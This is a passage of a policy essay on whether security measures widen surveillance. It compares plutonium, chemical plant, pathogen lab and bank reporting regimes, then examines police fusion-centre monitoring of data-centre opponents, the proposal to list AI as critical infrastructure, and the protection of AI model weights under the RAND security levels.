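Britain came closer, separating plutonium for decades, but it gave up its fast breeder programme in 1994 and ended up with about 140 tonnes in storage, nearly all at Sellafield in north-west England. Guarding one large store is a much smaller task than guarding shipments between dozens of factories and reactors. In 2025 the government decided to turn the plutonium into a form suitable for burial. West Germany abandoned its main reprocessing plant in 1989 and never started its breeder reactor, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

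France provides the best test. Since the 1980s it has separated plutonium at La Hague in Normandy, driven it under escort across the country to a fuel factory at Marcoule, and used the fuel in some twenty reactors. France is still a democracy, and it has never searched a city for stolen plutonium or declared martial law because of it. This is strong evidence against Jungk's claim that nuclear technology as such produces an authoritarian state, but weaker evidence against Ayres and Flowers, who were considering a larger plutonium trade. The French system moves about ten tonnes a year along one main route, and state-controlled companies run it. Ayres's most drastic predictions also depended on people stealing plutonium and threatening to use a bomb, which has not happened in any country.

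Their milder predictions were more accurate, sometimes even where there was no plutonium trade. Vetting of nuclear workers became routine. Diamond (1981), a newspaper reporter on energy, listed the barriers, alarms, surveillance systems and readiness to use deadly force that US rules already required. In 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the AEC's successors, added requirements for background investigations, psychological assessments and continuing observation of anyone with unescorted access to a power plant. These rules still apply, and they cover thousands of workers who never come near separated plutonium, the material that first justified the vetting.

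Police also watched opponents of nuclear power. *Nukes and Civil Liberties* (1977), an article in the activist newspaper Fifth Estate, described American police files on nuclear critics, including one that the authorities apologized for and destroyed. In 2020, Reporterre and Mediapart reported that French investigators looking into opponents of a planned nuclear waste store at Bure had intercepted more than 85,000 calls and messages. A court later acquitted the defendants of criminal association. The investigation had started in response to damage that included a fire at a hotel, but the interception was out of proportion to what it proved.

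The technology Ayres had assumed also changed. *US News & World Report* revealed in 2005 that, after the attacks of September 2001, US officials had used better radiation detectors to check more than a hundred Muslim sites around Washington, including mosques and homes, without search warrants. The detectors let officials search without breaking down doors, which made each search less intrusive and much easier to repeat. Fear of al-Qaeda prompted the programme, which had nothing to do with the civilian nuclear industry.

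There were gains for liberty too. In 1985 the West German Constitutional Court strengthened freedom of assembly when it ruled on a ban on demonstrations against the Brokdorf nuclear plant. German protesters still rely on that judgment.

People disagree about whether the critics were right partly because they disagree about what the critics were predicting. Bradford (1981), in *Responses*, complained nearly two hours into a conference on nuclear power and civil liberties that nobody had offered a working definition of civil liberties. Elections, courts and a free press survived nuclear power without much trouble, but the record is clearly worse if the term also includes a worker's privacy or a protester's freedom from police files. Barton (1981), in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, described a third kind of loss, in which one emergency sets precedents that shape what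 officials and courts accept in the next. Without a nuclear theft, that possibility hasn't been tested either.

The police-state prediction therefore failed where it could be tested, though its most alarming parts were never tested. Surveillance of workers and opponents grew but stayed limited.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began in 2007, out of fear that terrorists would steal or blow up dangerous chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) identified high-risk sites, required their operators to write security plans and inspected the sites. By 2023 the rules covered about 3,200 of roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. From 2015 the programme also checked employees, and visitors with unescorted access to sensitive areas, against the government's terrorist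 watchlist.

The vetting program was checking about 500,000 people continuously when it ended, and over its lifetime it found 13 who were on the watchlist, or one for about every 38,000 people. It cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. The cost per match may understate the program's value, because the checks may have discouraged others from applying and one attacker inside a chemical plant could kill a great many people. But being on a watchlist doesn't prove that someone is a terrorist, and the figures don't show whether any of the 13 had planned anything.

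Congress renewed CFATS several times, then let it expire under its sunset clause in July 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a motion to take up the bill in the Senate. He objected mainly that the rules burdened business, kept new companies out and duplicated other programmes, rather than on privacy grounds. One senator could block the motion because the Senate was about to leave for its summer break and needed everyone's consent to act quickly.

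DHS lost its powers to inspect sites, demand information about chemicals and check workers against the watchlist. Staff available for chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025, as part of wider cuts. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that the programme was still lapsed in 2026.

Chemical companies wanted the vetting back. They told GAO that losing it was their most serious security problem, because only the government can search the watchlist. GAO recommended a voluntary scheme, but DHS rejected it in August 2026, noting that the old legal framework had gone. This runs against the theory of agency incentives, since the firms asked for surveillance of their own staff and the agency refused. Staff cuts may explain much of the refusal, but the sunset clause still worked, and the agency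 didn't try very hard to undo it.

The lapse also took away the protection of inspections, which had been finding unmonitored alarm systems and unfinished background checks. Sites may have kept up their standards voluntarily, but DHS can no longer check.

### Pathogen laboratories

In the United States, anyone who works with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax or ricin, needs government approval. Congress tightened the rules after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people. The FBI checks each applicant's records for a fixed list of disqualifications, including serious criminal convictions and unlawful presence in the country.

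At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people. During that year it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. The most common reason for refusal was being in the country unlawfully, which applied to seven of the 18. Those seven may have posed no danger, so the refusals don't show how many bioterrorists the program stopped.

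The anthrax case itself shows the limits of such vetting. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army laboratory scientist who was already authorised to handle anthrax. He killed himself before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the question. Regulators nevertheless responded to the risk of a trusted insider by requiring institutions, from 2012, to assess the suitability of people working with the most dangerous agents and to keep watching for changes in their behaviour.

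The scrutiny became deeper but hardly spread to new groups. The number of registered institutions fell from about 290 in 2015 to 230 now. The rules apply to people who handle a short, published list of materials, so officials can't easily apply them to anyone else. They have no sunset clause and have lasted more than twenty years, but the danger they address has lasted too. Scientists face delays and paperwork, and some have given up the work, but very little has changed for the public.

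### Bank customers

Bank secrecy rules, by contrast, have come to cover more transactions. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 targeted tax evasion and organised crime. Under the rules that followed, banks report cash transactions above $10,000. The government has never raised that limit for inflation, and $10,000 in 1970 is equivalent to more than $80,000 today. As a result, many more ordinary transactions come under the rule each year without a vote to extend it.

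Since 1996 banks have also had to report transactions that look suspicious, even if they can't identify a crime, and they are forbidden to tell the customer. Banks filed about 163,000 such reports in 2000. In the 2023 fiscal year the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects them, received about 4.6 million from all kinds of financial business, as well as 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. Reports of suspicious transactions increased partly because Congress and regulators extended the duty to casinos, brokers and other firms. Banks also have the same incentive as security agencies to watch too much, since regulators fine them for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer.

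After September 2001 Congress also added intelligence and counter-terrorism to the Act's aims and required banks to verify the identity of new customers. Koops would not call this function creep, because Congress voted for it openly, but intelligence agencies were now reading customers' records as well as tax and criminal investigators. The courts did little to stop this. The Supreme Court had held in 1976 that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records held by their bank.

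More recent extensions needed no new law. In March 2025, to combat drug cartels, FinCEN ordered money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 postal areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200 instead of the usual $10,000. Federal judges blocked the order for some businesses that sued, and FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 that September. Many of the people reported under the first order would have been sending wages home or cashing small cheques.

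Evidence of political use is more disputed. In 2024 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published documents about the investigation of the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The staff reported that FinCEN had circulated material suggesting that banks search payment messages for terms such as "Trump" and "MAGA", and that Bank of America had given the FBI a list of customers who had used its cards in Washington around that date. The committee majority had an obvious interest in finding political use, and the FBI was investigating a serious crime. Even so, using a card in Washington is not suspicious in itself, and the customers could not object because they didn't know the bank had shared their data.

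Congress's auditors calculated in 2024 that investigators had looked at only about one in twenty of the cash transaction reports filed over the previous decade. Banks see this as proof that the system wastes their money. The low rate protects privacy only partly, because the unread reports stay in a database that hundreds of agencies can search later.

The Treasury has scaled back one part of the system. In March 2025 it exempted all companies formed in the United States from a 2021 law that required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned them. But the core reporting duties have lasted more than fifty years, and they are the closest model for proposals to check the customers of cloud computing companies.

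### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who was watched | How many | What happened to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic secrecy, 1946 | People with access to restricted data | Everyone with a clearance | Economic controls loosened; secrecy and vetting remain |
| Plutonium safeguards, 1970s | Nuclear workers; some opponents | Thousands of workers; opponents unknown | Large-scale trade never came; vetting spread to ordinary power plants |
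| Klaus Traube, 1976 | One nuclear executive and his guests | One household | Exposed by a leak; the minister later resigned |
| Chemical plants, 2007 | Employees and unescorted visitors | About 500,000 | Lapsed in July 2023 and not restored |
| Pathogen laboratories, 2003 | People who handle listed agents | 8,902 approved in 2024 | Deeper checks, but for a small and stable group |
| Banks, 1970 | Customers of financial businesses | About 25 million reports in fiscal 2023 | Spread to new firms, purposes and amounts |

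Surveillance stayed narrow where the rules tracked a dangerous material or a particular place, and grew most where they tracked customers. Nearly everyone in law enforcement can use a record of who moved money, while a record of who entered a chemical plant is of little use to a tax inspector or a burglary detective. Each agency that gains access to the financial records therefore has a reason to keep the system going. The size of the danger seems to matter less. The bank rules cover by far the most people, even though plutonium and anthrax could kill far more people than a suspicious bank transfer.

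The Atomic Energy Commission started with enormous central authority but lost much of its economic power within twenty years. The bank reporting system gave records to hundreds of agencies without putting any one of them in charge.

These few cases, nearly all American, were chosen because they are well documented and resemble AI infrastructure in some way. They are not a random sample, and scandals leave better records than systems that worked quietly. A list that included airport screening, or the fusion centres where US agencies pool intelligence, might look worse, while a list of ordinary factory safety rules would look better. The contrast between sites and customers also rests heavily on the banks. CFATS complicates that contrast because it ended through a sunset clause and a blocked Senate vote, and with a few more hours of Senate time it might still be checking half a million people.

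## Has protecting data centres widened police surveillance?

Since late 2025, American police intelligence offices have collected and circulated information about people who oppose data centres, including some who had only posted about them online. By contrast, the rules that secured chemical plants and pathogen laboratories put hardly anyone under observation except employees and visitors. Journalists have published or described enough of the documents to establish that the offices monitored opponents of data centres. It is much less clear how many people this affects, or whether the same offices would have watched some other group of protesters if nobody had built the data centres.

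### Fusion centres and their record

Most of the documents come from fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. States and cities set them up after the attacks of September 2001, because agencies had failed to share what they knew about the hijackers. There are now about eighty. Analysts gather tips, reports of suspicious activity and social media posts, compare them with police databases, and write bulletins for other forces. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supplies money, staff and a network for sharing the bulletins, so a paragraph about one blog in Philadelphia can reach officers across the country. Most centres first focused on terrorism but soon took on ordinary crime and natural disasters.

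In 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a two-year bipartisan inquiry into what fusion centres had contributed to federal counter-terrorism. Its staff reviewed the 610 reports that DHS had drafted from the centres' information over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules that protect civil liberties. Only 94 of the published reports that the staff examined had any connection with terrorism, and the staff found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot. DHS didn't know how much it had spent on the centres, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

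One of the false alarms came in 2011, when the Illinois fusion centre reported that hackers in Russia had destroyed a pump at a local water utility. One of the utility's contractors had logged in from Russia while on a family holiday there.

DHS called the Senate report out of date and misleading, and said the investigators had refused to look at relevant data. The investigators also concentrated on reports sent to Washington, so they largely missed any help fusion centres gave local detectives with robberies or missing persons. The evidence is now more than fifteen years old, but the report is still the most thorough outside study of what fusion centres produce.

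Fusion centres have long reported on protesters. Sledge and Biddle (2026) recall in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* that the centres warned local police about Black Lives Matter and about opponents of two oil pipelines, Keystone XL and Line 3. The Guardian reported in 2015 that the FBI's Houston office had opened files on Keystone XL campaigners and cultivated informants among them without the approvals its own rules required. In Minnesota, state regulators required Enbridge, the company building Line 3, to reimburse police for the cost of dealing with the protests. Enbridge had paid about $2.4 million by October 2021, according to the Guardian. This spared local taxpayers the expense, but it meant a company was paying for the policing of its own critics.

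The best-documented data-centre bulletin came from Pennsylvania, which had an earlier scandal of this kind. In 2010 Governor Ed Rendell apologised because the state's homeland security office had hired a private firm whose reports covered people campaigning against gas drilling, among others.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, produced its bulletin on data centres on 4 December 2025, and The Intercept published it the following June. The analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists, a police term that covers everyone from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region. They had "medium confidence" that such sites might face physical or cyber attacks, but acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any near Philadelphia.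 They also named three planned data centres as possible sites of future protests.

There was some evidence behind this, but not much. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) reports that users of a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites had talked about burning data centres down or visiting them with explosives. Other examples were much weaker. Sledge and Biddle found that they included a Facebook meme and references to a movement against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. The analysts cited news stories, a journal article and DHS reports on openly available information. It is therefore unclear whether Philadelphia officers found the posts themselves or took them from DHS, in which case a federal agency had been collecting them first.

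Much of the criticism concerns the phrase "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US constitution protects. Sledge and Biddle report that the analysts treated this activity as an "indicator" of risk from violent extremists. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes the phrase in a list of forms that local opposition might take, alongside vandalism and ordinary protests. The difference matters because police who expect a noisy demonstration can reasonably plan for it, and may need to close a road, but if they treat it as a sign of coming terrorism, everyone who attends becomes a possible lead.

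Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, would not discuss the bulletin or whether the monitoring continued. He said that officers at the centre routinely analyse public information to spot threats to many kinds of target, and that their assessments do not describe lawful activity as criminal. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, called the bulletin another attempt to demonise community opposition. The Intercept's headline that police "admit" to tracking protected activity goes further than Gripp's statement. The Philadelphia Inquirer could not independently verify the bulletin, though the police did not dispute it.

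Published accounts describe the people who wrote the posts as unidentified, so the bulletin looks more like a survey of what people were saying than a set of files on individuals. But an officer who reads it could look up the blog, and whoever runs a small local website may be easy to identify.

### The thousand pages

A much larger collection became public in May 2026, when WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished material from DHS, the FBI and fusion centres around the country. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* summarises the findings. Agencies had begun to write about "anti-tech violent extremism", a term WIRED could not find in any public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism. Analysts at New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that disruption from AI over the next five years might set off large protests,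 which could turn into unrest and violence. Several fusion centres were tracking town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres planned for their neighbourhoods.

Police may attend a public meeting like anyone else, and a meeting that has drawn threats may need an officer at the door. The concern is what gets recorded and shared. An analyst's note that a meeting took place and that people were angry does little harm to privacy, but a list of who spoke, shared across the fusion-centre network, would be much harder to justify. It is unclear from the summaries of WIRED's reporting which kind of record the centres made.

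The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center covers the largest cluster of data centres in the world. Its documents list "observation" and "photography" of AI data centres as suspicious activities, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that suspicious activity reports are unreliable, often describe innocent behaviour, and let officers see what they want to see.

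Both categories have been in the national standard for suspicious activity reports since the late 2000s, before the dispute over AI. The standard includes a reminder that photography is usually lawful and that officers need a further reason to report it. In 2004, before the standard existed, guards stopped James Prigoff, an art photographer in his seventies, from taking pictures of a brightly painted gas tank near Boston, and counter-terrorism agents later came to his home in California. He and four other people sued over the standard in 2014, but a federal appeals court ruled against them.

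So Northern Virginia's analysts were probably applying an existing list to a new kind of building. At data centres, though, an unusual number of innocent people do things on the list. Residents photograph diesel generators to complain about fumes, and reporters photograph construction sites. An attacker planning a route through the fence would want pictures too, but there are far fewer attackers than residents with complaints.

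The collection is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Fusion centres forward one another's bulletins, so a thousand pages from many agencies could reflect extensive monitoring or just repetition. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* says only that the documents "purportedly" show what WIRED described. One freelance reporter, Daniel Boguslaw, wrote both the WIRED story and several later ones on the same subject, but the Philadelphia bulletin, which two other reporters obtained, independently supports his main finding.

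### Companies that collect intelligence

Private firms also sell threat reports on data-centre critics. Boguslaw (2026), writing in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, obtained such reports from corporate intelligence companies. One of them, RANE Network, had sent a product offering to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states. He notes that hundreds of local groups from across the political spectrum now oppose data centres over electricity prices, the environment, jobs and the influence of large technology companies. A company that sells threat reports has a reason to describe such a movement as dangerous.

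AI developers are also hiring for this work. In September 2026 The American Prospect described a posting for an Anthropic job, paying between $180,000 and $230,000, to identify, track and investigate threats to the company. The posting listed "activism" as a threat alongside terrorism, crime and hostile states, and the job called for "deep-dive research" on specific people and events. A company can have an innocent reason to want to know about a march outside its office, but an employee in this job could also compile a file on a campaigner without the legal limits that apply to the police.

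RANE's offering is some evidence for the theory that firms and agencies share an interest in surveillance, because it shows a private firm trying to sell to a federal body. Stronger evidence would be a police bulletin containing material from a company's file on a named critic, or a company's file containing police information about one.

### The president's memorandum

Federal policy has also encouraged police to look for political motives. On 22 September 2025 President Trump issued an order designating antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. Three days later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which directs the Justice Department and other agencies to investigate and prosecute organised political violence. *AI Makes Surveillance Simple* (2026), by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, quotes the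 beliefs that the memorandum and related orders link to such violence. These include "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender.

The beliefs quoted there do not include opposition to AI. The memorandum may have influenced the analysts behind the Philadelphia bulletin, but this is unproven. The obvious link is anti-capitalism, since an anti-capitalist blog supplied some of the posts in the bulletin. But fusion centres were reading such blogs long before 2025, and the bulletin does not list the memorandum among its sources.

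NSPM-7 may matter more to the FBI. Under the bureau's rules, an agent can open an assessment, the lowest level of inquiry, without any facts suggesting that a particular person has done wrong. The agent needs only an authorised purpose, such as preventing a federal crime, and may not act "solely" because of constitutionally protected speech. According to an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the memorandum supplies that purpose in advance, so an agent who looks into an anti-capitalist can say that the reason was preventing political violence, not the person's opinions. The rule could plausibly work this way in practice, but a presidential memorandum cannot override the constitution, and a court might still find that the stated purpose was a pretext.

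Some local police have followed the president's lead on antifa. *Local Cops Echo Trump's "Terrorist Org" Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) describes a bulletin that a fusion centre in the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office sent a month after the September order. In it, the centre called the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning legal group, antifa's "legal representative" and treated inflatable animal costumes at protests as propaganda. Brendan McQuade, who studies fusion centres at the University of Southern Maine, told Sledge that the centres were responding to incentives set from the top. A White House spokesperson replied that the memorandum was aimed at people engaged in organised political violence. If fusion centres respond this way to statements about antifa, they could do the same with statements about AI.

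In September 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026), Trump himself was casting Americans who oppose AI and data centres as agents of China, and a new Justice Department warning led critics to fear prosecutions. In securitisation theory, casting opponents this way is a securitising move because it turns a dispute about electricity bills into a question of loyalty. Its success depends on prosecutors, judges and police chiefs, some of whom have members of residents' groups among their voters.

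### The agencies' case

Real attacks give the police some grounds for concern about violence over AI. In April 2026 someone firebombed the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. New York's analysts cited the case of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI. Investigators have linked the group to several killings, none of which was an attack on a data centre.

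Data centres have been the target of at least one serious plot. In 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, hoping to knock out much of the internet. His motive was hostility to the government, not to AI. A member of the public saw his posts on a militia forum and told the FBI, and agents arrested him as he collected what he believed were explosives from an undercover officer. He was sentenced to ten years in prison.

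The power equipment that serves a data centre is easier to attack than the building. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that substations and large transformers are often lightly guarded, and that replacing a transformer can take months or years. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and escaped. A fence around a data centre would not prevent such an attack, so police have a sound reason to seek warning before one starts.

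The Pendley case is the best argument for paying attention to what people write online. Without the posts, the FBI might not have found him. But the lead was a tip about one man who was describing plans, and the tipster did not need to collect the opinions of everyone who disliked Amazon. A bulletin about *Dune* references would not have helped. A general warning about data centres near Philadelphia would not have identified the person who attacked an AI executive's house four months later, although that attack bears out the analysts' broader fear that hostility to AI could turn violent.

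### Why most people flagged would be innocent

Searching critics of data centres for future attackers would mostly flag people who will never attack, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that a million people criticise data centres online and ten of them will go on to attack one. If an agency's screen caught 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else, it would be remarkably accurate for a prediction of violence, but it would flag about 10,000 harmless critics along with nine attackers.

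The screen flags nine of the ten attackers and misses one. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Each person on the agency's list of roughly 10,009 names therefore has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being an attacker.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future attackers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other critics | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

Whether the agency should investigate everyone on the list depends on whose losses it counts. In the earlier model of agency incentives, which used invented thresholds, an agency that ignored the harm to innocent people had a threshold of 1 in 10,000, so it would watch all 10,009 people. An agency that had to count that harm had a threshold of 1 in 100, so it would watch nobody on the list without further evidence.

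A flag starts an inquiry and does not lead directly to an arrest. A second check that was as accurate as the first and independent of it would reduce the list to about 108 people, eight of them attackers, which a small team could manage. A second look at the same person's posts is not independent, however, because someone with a taste for violent jokes will probably fail both checks. A different kind of evidence, such as a purchase of explosives, works much better, but to find it the agency has to look into the private lives of 10,000 people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

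The Philadelphia bulletin was a general warning and did not score individuals in this way. The example is closer to what the FBI may do next. Boguslaw reports in Reason, a libertarian magazine, on documents in which the bureau seeks AI tools to flag Americans before they act. With such tools, the first screening would take little labour, and the labour required has been one of the few things that kept lists short.

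### A new target, or more surveillance?

The documents show that agencies collected material about data-centre opponents and circulated it to other forces. They do not show that police arrested anyone for lawful opposition, or that fewer people came to meetings as a result. Nobody appears to have compared attendance before and after the bulletins became public, and doing so would be difficult because local opposition was growing quickly for other reasons. Other research suggests an effect is possible. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 Snowden disclosures, although reading them was legal.

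It is also hard to say what fusion centres would have done without data centres, since they already watched pipeline opponents and racial justice protesters. More recently, 404 Media used a public records request to obtain documents that show agencies monitoring activists who oppose Flock, which sells number-plate cameras to police, and trying to connect them with vandals who destroy the cameras. This closely resembles the data-centre bulletins, in that analysts put a large, lawful movement against a contested technology in the same warning as a few people who damage property.

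This suggests that fusion centres monitor whatever is controversial, and that data centres gave them a new subject more than a new method. On the available evidence, protecting data centres has widened the range of people whom police watch. However, the published accounts of the documents mention no new legal power and no additional analysts. If the number of analysts stayed the same, monitoring town halls about data centres left them less time for other work, and the total amount of surveillance may not have risen.

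The new label could change that. Once "anti-tech violent extremism" is an official category, officers can file reports under it, supervisors can count the reports, and agencies can cite the total when they ask for money. The count might rise only because the category exists. Data-centre disputes also occur in many towns with little history of protest, so bulletins about them cover people whom earlier bulletins did not. Signs of lasting change would include DHS and the FBI adopting the term in their public threat assessments and budget requests, and the centres continuing to write about a town's opponents after its data centre is built or cancelled.

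### The dispute over critical infrastructure

Since August 2026 the argument has shifted to a proposal that the United States should list AI as critical infrastructure. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The president chooses the sectors on the list. It has sixteen, including dams, nuclear facilities, energy and hospitals, each with a lead agency that coordinates its protection.

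The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS responsible for this work, has proposed four criteria for adding a sector. The assets must form a coherent group that provides common functions to the economy, government or society. Disrupting them would have to cause debilitating harm. Existing rules must be failing to manage risks across the sector. Finally, the sector must stand to gain from the coordination that listing brings.

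Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that usually campaigns for tighter AI regulation, argues in its August report that AI meets all four criteria. The third, on existing rules, is the hardest to meet. The group says two earlier candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, were not added to the list when President Biden renewed it in 2024. Officials thought space was already part of too many sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. The group replies that no existing authority covers AI's risks on the necessary scale, and that poisoned training data and stolen model weights have no equivalent elsewhere.

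The objection about space applies to AI more strongly than the group acknowledges. Information technology and communications are already listed sectors, and large cloud companies take part in the government's coordination with them, so many data centres already have some of the benefits of a listing. The proposal would add most for developers and their models, where the gap is clearest.

The dispute over surveillance depends on what information would go to whom. The group's proposals would create or strengthen three main channels for sharing information. The last column below is an inference, because the group's report does not discuss protesters or critics.

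| Channel | From | To | Content | People it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | AI companies | CISA | Serious cyber incidents | Suspected hackers; sometimes staff or customers |
| Intelligence estimates | Intelligence agencies | AI companies | Risks to the AI sector, as the law permits | Anyone whom analysts count as a risk |
| Security audits | Data-centre operators | A task force led by CISA | Physical, cyber and personnel security | Employees and contractors |

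The incident reports would fall under a 2022 law that gives companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These reports cover attacks on computers, so an angry speech at a planning meeting would not qualify. The audits would intrude more on people's lives, because checking personnel security usually means checking how a company vets its staff.

The intelligence estimates are the most open to misuse. The proposal puts no limit on what counts as a risk to the sector. The DHS intelligence office, which is part of the US intelligence community, already writes about domestic extremism and works with the fusion centres. An estimate that described local opponents as a threat could go to the companies they oppose.

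*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, citing sources who say that a listing "would serve largely to step up surveillance activities" against individual critics of AI. It doesn't name the sources, so readers cannot judge whether they took part in the lobbying, or whether they were describing its purpose or only predicting its effect. The August proposal does not support "largely", because most of it concerns standards, supply chains, research money and coordination between agencies. The intelligence channel could be misused, but the claim that misuse is possible is the weakest of the three that people make about security expansion.

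The history of the bulletins also suggests that critics can be monitored even if AI stays off the list. Philadelphia's analysts wrote about data-centre opponents without any such designation, and analysts at other centres wrote about opponents of police cameras. Surveillance of pipeline opponents did involve a listed sector, energy, but it doesn't seem to have required the listing. Blocking the designation would leave the existing monitoring in place.

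A federal listing of data centres as critical infrastructure could still harm protesters indirectly. After the 2016 demonstrations against the Dakota Access pipeline, more than a dozen states raised the penalties for trespass or damage at critical infrastructure. In Oklahoma, a person who damages such a site can face up to ten years in prison, and an organisation that conspires with a trespasser can be fined ten times as much as the individual. State legislatures write their own definitions, so a federal listing would not automatically bring data centres under these laws, but it would give supporters of the laws an argument for adding them.

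The other risk is secrecy. Since 2002 federal law has exempted information about critical infrastructure from public records requests when a company voluntarily submits it to DHS and asks for protection. An official listing as critical infrastructure would strengthen an AI company's claim to that protection. There is good reason to keep attackers from obtaining a list of weak points through a records request, but the exemption could also hide a company's reports about its critics. 404 Media's discovery of the Flock bulletins shows how much the public relies on records requests to learn what the police are doing.

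The choice of lead agency is also unsettled. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the August proposal would give the role to CISA. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* predicts bureaucratic difficulties because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. The choice matters to people worried about surveillance because CISA belongs to the same department as the intelligence office that works with fusion centres, while Commerce has no comparable domestic intelligence network. But CISA also has the most experience protecting infrastructure, and a less capable agency might leave the sites easier to attack.

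Some supporters of designating AI as critical infrastructure want the designation to carry few duties. SC Media's September commentary, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, argues that it should unlock resources and help companies recover from attacks without bringing heavy regulation. The US government had not made the designation by then, and campaigners were still pressing for it when Boguslaw's article appeared on 20 November 2026. Britain and Australia already treat data centres as critical infrastructure. Police in the United States began watching opponents of data centres before any such designation was made.

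## Does guarding model weights bring AI developers under state control?

Outside emergency powers, protecting model weights has so far given American officials more influence over AI developers and more information about them, but little power to forbid anything. Guarding weights mainly means watching the developers' own engineers, unlike the police bulletins, which covered residents outside the facilities. The strongest protection proposed in detail would have government agencies help screen those engineers and own the buildings where the models run.

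### The five security levels

The usual security scale comes from the 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by their staff, time and money. Each security level (SL) is the protection that would probably stop one class and all weaker ones. Irregular, a co-author's security firm, puts the number of distinct attack methods at 38 in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

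| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough upper scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

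The last step is the largest, because the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold and its staff have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a proposed standard, claims only that a system that meets it could "plausibly" stop such an operation.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an August 2025 essay, explains why companies would need government help to reach that level. No existing site could both make full use of frontier models and protect them from a determined state, and building one would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government also has things that companies can't easily buy, such as intelligence on foreign services and anti-tamper technology that it has sometimes declined to share. Nevo wants the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test important AI systems every three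 months by attacking them with break-ins, deception and undisclosed software flaws, which commercial testers can't imitate.

Nevo also argues that companies have too little market incentive to secure their models. A company whose model is stolen bears only part of the harm, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. That is a good reason for subsidies or common rules, but it doesn't show that the government must own anything. The case for state involvement is strongest for intelligence, vetting and armed defence. It is weaker for building data centres, on which the largest cloud companies already spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

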